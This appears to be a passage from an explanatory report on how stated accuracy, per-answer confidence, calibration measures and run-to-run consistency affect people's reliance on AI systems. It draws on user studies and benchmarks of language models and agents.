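Stated accuracy has less influence once people have seen some results. Halfway through the first speed-dating experiment, after 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model before they saw these scores, and 0.7% afterwards.

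Researchers call the score on that screen observed accuracy, but participants never learned which individual predictions were right, so it was a second stated figure, based on fewer and more recent cases. Users who never find out whether the AI's answers were correct will not have this score unless somebody compiles it for them.

If the new cases resemble the test cases, 20 results should hardly change a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy. Adding 16 correct answers out of 20 to 450 out of 500 lowers the estimate from 90% to 89.6%, while someone who started at 60% should move up only to 60.8%. An AI with a true accuracy of 90% would get 16 or fewer right out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is weak evidence against the stated figure. But if the new cases differ from the test cases, recent results may be the better guide. They were in this experiment, because the model was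 also right on 80% of the remaining cases.

The second experiment, with 757 people, used models that had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. After a perfect score, people told that their model was 90% accurate followed it more than people told that it was 60% accurate. After a score of 55%, there was no detectable difference. Disregarding a stated accuracy of 90% after such a low score is reasonable, because a model that was really 90% accurate would score that low less than once in 10,000 attempts. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), the higher figure had an effect whatever the model had scored. A bad record may therefore weaken the influence of stated accuracy without removing it.

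In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the same kind of task and also showed them the model's confidence in each prediction. Some participants had a model that was right on 55% of the first 20 cases. Before they learned this score, being told the model was 90% accurate rather than 60% raised their agreement with it by 2.9 percentage points and, when they had initially disagreed, made them 5.5 points more likely to switch to its answer.

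Once participants knew the model's score, it affected how often they switched to the model's answers much more than the stated accuracy did. People whose model had scored 95% switched more often than those whose model had scored 55%, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference between stated accuracies of 90% and 60% was 0.19 standard deviations. The scores were 40 percentage points apart and the stated accuracies 30, but those extra 10 points are not nearly enough to explain the larger effect. The model's confidence in a prediction affected how likely people thought it was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it.

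This time the model's recent record was misleading. In every group, the model was right on 80% of the remaining cases, while participants' own first answers were right on about 63%. People who had seen the model score 55% therefore had good reason to keep following it but could not know it. Yin and colleagues recommend that designers tell users how uncertain a score from a handful of cases is, so that users don't give up on an accurate system after an unlucky start.

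### When people overrate themselves

To use a stated accuracy properly, people also have to compare it with their own. After the halfway screen in the first speed-dating experiment, all ten groups agreed with the model more often, including people whose model had just scored 80% despite a stated accuracy of 90% or 95%. The screen also showed people their own accuracy, and only 3.4% had matched or beaten the model. Yin and colleagues conclude that people judge a model mainly by whether it does better than they do, and suggest that users first try a task alone to learn how accurate they are. However, every participant saw the screen, so practice or fatigue could have caused some of the rise in agreement.

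He and colleagues considered a different explanation for underreliance, that people do not properly understand accuracy percentages. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group saw both, plus an analogy saying that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

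Neither the figure nor the analogies had a significant effect on reliance. Participants made the right final decision 54% of the time with no figure, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy, and the drop in the analogy group was statistically significant. Yet the analogies seemed to make the figure clearer to people who were familiar with the thing the AI was compared to. These people found the analogy more useful and felt they understood the AI better. In a second study, 248 people worked with all three analogies, and their reliance was much the same with each, even though few knew anything about French trains.

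The AI was right on seven of the ten loans in the first study, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%, but participants averaged 52%. He and colleagues suspect that participants overrated their own ability, and that the analogies made the AI's fallibility more vivid, so relying on it seemed riskier to them than relying on themselves. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and came to distrust the AI as well. However, the researchers did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so this explanation is untested.

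Participants also had little ability to tell good advice from bad. About half of their mistakes came from agreeing with the AI when it was wrong. Given their average score, this means they agreed with roughly four in five of its wrong recommendations and only two in three of its right ones. In a pilot study, people working without the AI were right on just 43% of the loans, worse than chance. Participants would have done best to follow the AI every time, but they did not, even when told it was 75% accurate.

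These results are consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where stated accuracies of 60% and 70% had no effect either. He and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect an effect that explained about 6% of the variation in behaviour. In the first speed-dating experiment, stated accuracy explained only 3.6% of the variation in agreement, so He and colleagues could easily have missed a similar effect.

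Stating a higher accuracy made no clear difference in an experiment by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They asked 94 people to judge whether 192 pairs of photographs showed the same man or two different men. Each participant judged a quarter of the pairs alone and the rest with an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI's accuracy was 95% for one set, 70% for another and unknown for the third, but they used the same AI throughout, and it was about 93% accurate.

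People did better with the AI than without it, although the improvement with a stated accuracy of 70% fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The three AI conditions did not differ significantly, either overall or for right and wrong advice separately. On average, participants did not outperform the AI in any of them.

The experiment provides little evidence about overreliance because the AI was wrong on only 14 pairs, so each participant saw just three or four pieces of wrong advice in each condition. The high figure may have made people less careful, since wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly more when the AI's stated accuracy was 95% than when it was 70% or unknown. However, direct comparisons of how people handled the wrong advice found no significant differences.

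### When the test figure misleads

A test figure is a good guide to future accuracy only if future cases resemble the test cases. The face-matching AI shows how far the two can diverge. Kokje and colleagues tested it on roughly equal numbers of pairs from a set of Arab faces and a set of white faces. It made 11 of its 14 errors on the Arab faces, so its accuracy was about 89% on those and 97% on the others. To estimate its accuracy on a different mix of faces, one multiplies each rate by that group's share of the cases and adds the results:

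- Nine in ten faces Arab: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 97% ≈ 90%
- Nine in ten faces white: 0.1 × 89% + 0.9 × 97% ≈ 96%

Neither estimate accounts for poor photographs. The test pictures were all neatly cropped and taken from the front, but face-matching systems are less accurate when the lighting is bad or the image quality is low.

Test cases can also be artificial. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI's 87% accuracy was measured on reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and researchers had paid people to write the fake ones. Real fraudsters may write differently. Lai and Tan point out that a fraudster could even copy a genuine review word for word, which no system that looks only at the text could detect.

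Even when the test set is realistic, users may not bring the AI a typical mix of cases. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the researchers' choice of reviews cut the AI's accuracy from 86% to 50%. Accuracy could also drop in an office where staff consult the AI only about cases they find difficult. With a chatbot, each person asks a different mix of questions, so a single benchmark score may reflect hardly anyone's experience.

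An average can also hide very uneven performance. In *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* (Talone, 2019), participants worked with a robot in a virtual-reality search operation. The robot was 90% reliable in some surroundings and 10% reliable in others. If it had spent equal time in each, its overall accuracy would have been 50%, far from its actual reliability in either. Participants who knew what affected the robot's reliability relied on it more appropriately than those who had only minimal information. When developers know that accuracy varies this way, separate figures for each kind of case are more useful than the average. Yin and colleagues also suggest publishing a summary of the test data so that users can judge how closely it matches their own cases.

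### What EU law requires

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to disclose how accurate the systems are. Providers must supply instructions that state the accuracy the system achieved in testing, the accuracy that "can be expected", and the metrics used. The instructions must also describe the system's intended purpose and the limitations of its performance.

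These obligations do not apply yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards that explain how providers can comply.

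Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers, the organisations that use these systems. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system would receive the accuracy figure, but Article 13 does not itself require the bank to pass the figure on to the loan officers who use it. A separate duty, which already applies, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

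## Showing the AI's confidence in each answer

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, confidence values differ from one answer to the next, so they might show a user which of the AI's answers to reject. Whether they improve decisions depends on how closely they track the AI's accuracy and on whether the user can do better than the AI on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Overriding low-confidence answers

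Suppose an AI has high confidence in half its answers and low confidence in the rest. It is right on 95% of the high-confidence half and 65% of the low-confidence half, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who is right 75% of the time on both halves should follow the AI every time if they know only its overall accuracy. If they can also see its confidence, they can follow it on the high-confidence half and use their own answers on the rest:

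team accuracy = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%

The extra five points come entirely from the low-confidence half, where the user is more accurate than the AI. But cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for the user too. If the user is right on only 60% of them, overriding the AI there lowers the team's accuracy to 77.5%. The user would then do better to follow the AI every time, and the confidence values would be no help, unless the user can also tell which of their own answers are right.

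Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, participants made 40 predictions, each time choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Before choosing, some saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 its prediction was correct for similar people. The researchers checked that these figures were well calibrated and drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%.

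When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see the confidence values adopted its answer more often than those who could not. Participants without the values relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. Yet the two groups' final answers were about equally accurate.

The AI was right in 75% of cases and participants in 65%. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every confidence band, including the lowest, so although they had the case-by-case information that Guo and colleagues recommend, they had no better answers to replace the AI's weak ones. In the highest bands, they usually agreed with the AI already, so switching to its answer could make little difference.

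Zhang and colleagues also tested whether having information the AI lacked would help participants. Half of them worked with an AI that had no data on people's marital status. This made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, but the test was weak because leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy by only one percentage point. With nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

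### Measuring calibration

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the AI's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin and acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right. Suppose the AI in the example states 90% confidence for the more accurate half of its answers and 80% for the less accurate half. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 15 percentage points, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated AI has an ECE of 0.

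ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and this AI is overconfident on one half of its answers and underconfident on the other. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all the answers went into one bin, the average confidence would be 85% and the accuracy 80%, so the ECE would fall to 0.05.

Confidence values can have a low ECE without being useful. If the AI attached 80% to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but users would learn only its overall accuracy. Researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher value than every wrong one. The AI in the example scores 0.73 whether it labels the two halves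 of its answers 90% and 80% or 95% and 65%, because AUROC depends only on how the confidence values rank the answers.

If users only double-check the AI's least confident answers, its confidence scores need to reliably rank answers by how likely they are to be right. The scores also need to be well calibrated if users compare the AI's percentage with their own chance of being right.

### Where the values come from

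Many AI models calculate a probability for each possible output, and developers can display the probability of the selected output as the model's confidence. These probabilities are often far too high. Developers can correct them with temperature scaling, which uses cases with known answers to adjust a single setting that makes the probabilities less extreme. With a language model, developers can also estimate confidence by asking the model to state it or by checking how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

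*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared three of these options in a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had to pick it out from as many as 24 similar ones. The model chose correctly in 53% of 554 placements. The researchers separately asked it to state its confidence, divided among all the available pieces.

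| Source of confidence | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Output probability after temperature scaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Temperature scaling and asking the model how confident it was both brought its average confidence close to its actual accuracy. But neither method was clearly better than the raw probabilities at identifying wrong placements, because the small differences in AUROC were not statistically significant. Asking is sometimes the only option, because the providers of many commercial models do not release output probabilities.

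Stated confidence also did not reflect one common cause of error. When the researchers replaced distinctive pieces with look-alikes, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty barely changed. It tended to choose a look-alike with almost as much confidence as it had given the correct piece.

#### Training a second model to predict errors

Another approach is to train a second model to predict whether the first one is right. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this with two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate at recognising ten kinds of animal and vehicle. One used its output probability as its confidence. The other took its confidence from a separate neural network trained to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for incorrect ones.

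Eight staff at HRL Laboratories, a research company, worked through 50 images with each classifier. They saw each image with a message indicating whether the classifier needed help, and had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They saw the classifier's label and confidence score only afterwards, so the request for help guided each decision. A request appeared when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50%, fell five points when a participant ignored a request, and rose five points when they stepped in unasked.

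With the trained self-assessment, participants let through an average of 2.4 wrong labels per session, compared with 4.8 with the other classifier. They also took over unnecessarily 4.1 times instead of 9.4, and the team's accuracy was 95% instead of 90%. The researchers again found significant improvements in a second round with eight more people and a different rule for requesting help.

Judging from these figures, participants almost never mislabelled an image themselves. They were far more accurate than the classifier on the images it was likely to get wrong, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants had no such advantage. This study's images were also unusually clear, and all its participants had experience with AI. People whose own answers are less reliable would gain less from the same requests.

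Participants reported about 34% more trust in the self-assessing classifier in the first round, although it was no more accurate than the other one. Parakh, Bowers and Feigh suggest a possible reason in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*: when a system reports low confidence, people may rely less on that suggestion but trust the system more overall, much as they respect a colleague who admits to being unsure.

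### How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Language models tend to be overconfident, particularly on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

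The researchers varied difficulty within a single task by asking the models to guess how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. A user who learns from easy questions how far to trust a model's confidence will therefore trust it too much on hard ones. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others.

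More recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367.

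Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so this doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. But Flash-Lite scored worse than 0.25, which no perfectly calibrated model can do, so its stated confidence was misleading.

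Even very capable models can greatly overestimate their chance of solving problems at the limit of their ability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false answer. The model estimated its chance of success on the other 87 at 62% on average, but it solved nine of them (10%).

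The model's estimates were still useful for choosing what to work on. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70, and the estimates had an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which used related methods. How the researchers chose the problems also made overconfidence more likely, because a list of problems that a model predicts it will solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

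#### Comparing confidence between models

Confidence scores that correctly rank one model's answers may fail when users compare answers from different models. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, working with 16 AI agents over 24 games. On some questions, the team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Across 1,440 such decisions, teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the agents' answers, while an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time.

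One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams said had influenced their decisions. Teams mostly cited agreement between the agents (55% of decisions) or their own knowledge (35%). They cited confidence scores in only 2.2% of decisions, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. The more confident agent could be wrong. For example, asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

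The 52.3% figure is based on few decisions, and teams may have used confidence scores only when they had no other evidence. But the researchers found that when people and AI disagreed, model confidence was little better than chance at identifying who was right. They recommend calibrating different agents' confidence scores to a common scale.

On other questions, teams had to decide in advance whether to let an agent answer unchecked or mute it for the rest of the game. Across 387 of these decisions, the agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of what teams did. This fits Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that a model's record affected reliance more than its confidence in each prediction. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. One team muted an agent immediately after it gave a wrong answer with 90% confidence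 ("Willy Wonka" instead of "Christ").

### Numbers, bands and hedged wording

Designers can show confidence as a percentage, a frequency such as "9 times out of 10", or a band such as high, medium or low. Bands are quick to read, but they can hide whether the AI is more likely to be right than the user. Someone who is right 75% of the time should override answers with a 65% chance of being right and follow those with an 85% chance. A band running from 60% to 90% gives both the same label.

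Chatbots more often express confidence in words, which people interpret in very different ways. According to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. They also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event rather than a rare one.

The words a model uses to express confidence also depend on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese weakened its claims, whereas 80% of those in Mandarin strengthened them. This broadly follows how speakers of each language express themselves, so a hedge in one language may carry less information than a hedge in another. Earlier research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived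 Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found that a model's hedges often don't match its own probabilities.

#### Hedging the right answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges help people spot errors. They showed 210 people recorded conversations from the puzzle game and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice of piece or step in. The AI had chosen correctly in only 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

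| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the puzzle board | 65% | 30% |

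People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably, even though it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to wrong moves helped further, and participants who saw them judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real system could do.

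When the model's stated uncertainty determined which moves to hedge, most of the benefit disappeared. About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges were little better than random. They also did harm, because participants accepted only 49% of the correct moves that carried a hedge, compared with 87% when the same moves had none. Overall, people who saw these hedges were not significantly better or worse at telling correct moves from wrong ones than those who saw only the description. With longer use, people might also start to ignore hedges that often prove needless.

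The models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted. GPT-4.1 produced clarifying questions after only 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 after 16.7% and GPT-5.5 after 6.2%. Unprompted hedges would therefore be rare as well as poorly placed.

#### Explaining why the AI is uncertain

Users cannot tell from a confidence value what the AI is uncertain about. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes a method for explaining a fact-checking model's uncertainty. It finds the phrases in a claim and two pieces of evidence that most strongly agree or conflict, then prompts or steers the model to explain how they affect its certainty. The version whose explanations kept closer to these phrases reflected the model's uncertainty more faithfully, but people found the other version more helpful.

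The thesis also includes *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment in which trust correlated moderately with reliance. Participants saw a claim, the AI's verdict and its certainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and the rest saw no explanation. Everyone could open two passages of evidence before deciding whether to accept the verdict.

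Participants rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful. Most preferred to check for themselves; 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They consulted the evidence less often when they had an explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. Usefulness ratings do not show whether explaining uncertainty helped people reject wrong verdicts. But the results suggest that a confidence display should make the answer easy to check, since many users will check if they can.

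### What miscalibrated confidence does to users

Users who cannot check an AI's answer may assume its confidence is accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was 70% accurate in every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

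Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. Their misuse rate, a measure of following wrong advice, was 41%, compared with 28% for people with the well-calibrated AI. The underconfident AI raised the disuse rate, a measure of rejecting correct advice, from 73% to 83%. The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence was well calibrated, but only by 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

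Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 new participants, telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated and giving them feedback during practice. This time, about three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the fault. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and the final results were not significantly better. These participants trusted the AI's predictions less, although its accuracy had not changed. In principle, they could have subtracted ten points from each confidence value and otherwise treated the AI as before.

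With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers to a question about moving dots, along with its confidence. The dots gave no clue to the right answer, so participants had to judge from the confidence alone whether the AI was correct. They learned the result after each of 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI judged 55% of its answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% that people with a well-calibrated AI reached by the end.

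The researchers modelled how participants converted the AI's stated confidence, c, into a belief about its accuracy, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the belief responds to changes in confidence. At the average starting values (b = 0.60, w = 0.69), someone would interpret 10% confidence as a 29% chance of being right, 50% as 65%, and 90% as 89%. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w according to how far the belief was from the result. Someone with an overconfident AI can correct for the overconfidence by lowering b.

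For another group, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. These participants had to make w negative, so that higher confidence lowered their estimate of the AI's accuracy. In the last 20 trials, 44% of them still judged at most 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

The experiment was unusually favourable to learning. Right and wrong answers had such different confidence values that a perfect observer could have told them apart 97% of the time, and participants always found out immediately whether the AI was right. Real confidence values are usually less informative, and a user who learns the outcome weeks later, or never, has little chance to work out how to correct them.

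## Showing how consistent the AI is

Confidence describes a single answer, while consistency describes several together. An AI can be consistent in four ways:

- **Repeated runs:** it gives the same answer when it receives the same input again.
- **Reworded inputs:** it gives the same answer when a user makes the same request in different words.
- **Updates:** a new version still gets right what the old version got right.
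- **Announced strategy:** it acts in the way it told the user it would.

An AI can be consistent in one way but not in others. For example, a model may give the same answer to a question a thousand times until its developer replaces it with a version that answers differently.

### Two AIs that are both 80% accurate

Suppose two AIs answer yes-or-no questions and are both right 80% of the time. The fixed-error AI always fails on the same fifth of the questions. The random-error AI has a 20% chance of failing on any question, each time it runs. Their accuracy is identical, but repeated runs show how different they are:

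| | Fixed-error AI | Random-error AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one run | 80% | 80% |
| Right by majority vote of three runs | 80% | 89.6% |
| Right on at least one of eight runs | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Right on all eight runs | 80% | 17% |

A majority vote over three runs helps the random-error AI because the vote is wrong only if at least two runs fail, so it is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But the AI rarely completes eight runs without a mistake (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Repetition makes no difference to the fixed-error AI.

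Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k, and the chance of success on every run pass^k. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average success rate, often from a single run, which cannot distinguish these two AIs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a separate score:

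outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the AI succeeds at a task. The fixed-error AI scores 1 and the random-error AI scores 0.36. An AI that fails at everything also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

Users of the fixed-error AI need to know which fifth of the questions it gets wrong. Someone who is right on 75% of those questions could answer them unaided, accept the AI's answers to the rest, and be right 95% of the time overall. Users of the random-error AI need to know that they can't predict which questions it will get wrong, and that it is worth asking the same question again. If three runs agree, their answer is right 98.5% of the time, and if they split two to one, the majority answer is right 80% of the time.

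Showing users "3 out of 3 runs agreed" would therefore be useful with the random-error AI but misleading with the fixed-error AI, whose runs always agree, even on the fifth of the questions it gets wrong. Before showing users how often runs agree, developers should measure how often unanimous answers are right on test cases.

### How consistent agents are from run to run

When an AI acts instead of answering, users often can't run it several times and take the majority result. An agent that sends a payment, for example, can't send it three times, so its users need to know how often it would complete a task correctly on every one of several attempts.

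*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 19 models completed 467 tasks that involve a series of requests to other software, such as renewing an expired login and then retrieving a record. Each model attempted each task five times. The models differed little in the share of tasks they completed at least once (85.4% to 92.3%), but much more in the share they completed all five times (42.2% to 86.1%).

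The lowest figure was for gpt-5.4-mini, a small model with an average success rate of 68.5%. If its failures had been equally likely on every task, it would have completed only 15% of tasks all five times, so even its errors had some pattern. For the strongest models, the share of tasks completed every time was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate. If an AI with an 88% success rate failed at random, that gap would be 35 points.

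On these tasks, the strongest models resemble the fixed-error AI, so a description of where they fail would help users more than repeated runs. But the benchmark may make these models look slightly more consistent than they are. All 19 models failed the same 18 tasks in every run, possibly because the instructions omitted steps that the grading software checked.

Other tasks produce much less consistent results. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested coding agents three times on each task. Agents typically completed a third to a half as many tasks on all three attempts as they did on at least one. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general assistant tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

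Results varied even though the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever they could. Small differences in how computers schedule and round their calculations can still change an output. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, so a supervisor who has watched an agent complete a task once may not recognise the steps it takes next time.

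The researchers' online dashboard includes a model whose accuracy is close to the 80% in the example. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.829 on airline customer service tasks. With only five runs per task, the random-error AI's expected score would rise by chance from 0.36 to about 0.49, so GPT-5.5 is closer to the fixed-error AI.

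Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 also gives a broader consistency score, which covers the agent's steps and costs as well as its results. The score was 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on a second benchmark. Like an accuracy figure, a consistency figure may not apply to other kinds of work. It also applies only to the model tested, and developers have since released stronger models.

### The same request in different words

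Rabanser and colleagues also had another AI write five rewordings of each task, and compared the agents' accuracy on the two sets:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks (at most 1)

GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1 on the airline tasks. Several models did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the general assistant tasks, which often involve searching the web. The researchers suggest that if an agent interprets a reworded question slightly differently, it may start a different search, and each later step then takes it further off course.

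Even when an AI has a perfect prompt robustness score, rewording a request can change the result for an individual user. Suppose an AI fails on 20 of 100 tasks, and on a different 20 after the tasks are reworded. The result has changed on 40 tasks, but accuracy is still 80%, so prompt robustness is 1. The share of tasks with the same result under both wordings would be more useful to users. If that share is low, users should know that a failed request may succeed when reworded. Otherwise, they may conclude that the AI cannot do the task.

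### Learning where an AI fails

Users can sometimes work out an AI's error boundary if it is simple and regular enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in which online workers checked objects on an imaginary assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned them nothing.

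The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. With the random-error AI, accepting every recommendation would have earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who knew exactly where the fixed-error AI failed would have averaged 3.2 cents per object.

Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as failing on red squares, than when they followed two, such as failing on red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible patterns to consider.

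Learning even a simple rule could take a long time. One worker, whose Marvin failed on all small circles, first learned to reject its advice on small red ones. The worker then made mistakes on small blue circles, and later on another small red one, before realising that colour was irrelevant. The worker made most of these mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

The researchers then made the errors less regular. In some versions, Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others. Workers found this harder than a perfectly regular pattern but still improved with practice. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not. In that version, the share of workers making the right choice stayed close to 50% throughout.

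Some of these workers may have seen the pattern but decided that accepting advice outside it was not worth the risk, because errors there cut the average gain from 4 cents to 1. The groups were small, with 25 workers each. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, but this may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are easier to predict. They also point out that regular errors can look random when they depend on something the user cannot see. A medical AI might always fail on patients with a particular test result, but a doctor who does not see that result would notice only occasional, unexplained mistakes. Developers can test whether seemingly random errors are regular by running the AI repeatedly on the same cases, which a user who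 sees each case once cannot do.

### When an update moves the errors

Once users have learned where an AI fails, an update can make their knowledge wrong. Bansal and colleagues describe a measure of how much of it survives:

compatibility = inputs both versions get right / inputs the old version got right

Suppose the developer replaces the fixed-error AI, which got 80 of 100 questions right, with a version that gets 85 right. The new version fails on eight questions that the old one got right, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%.

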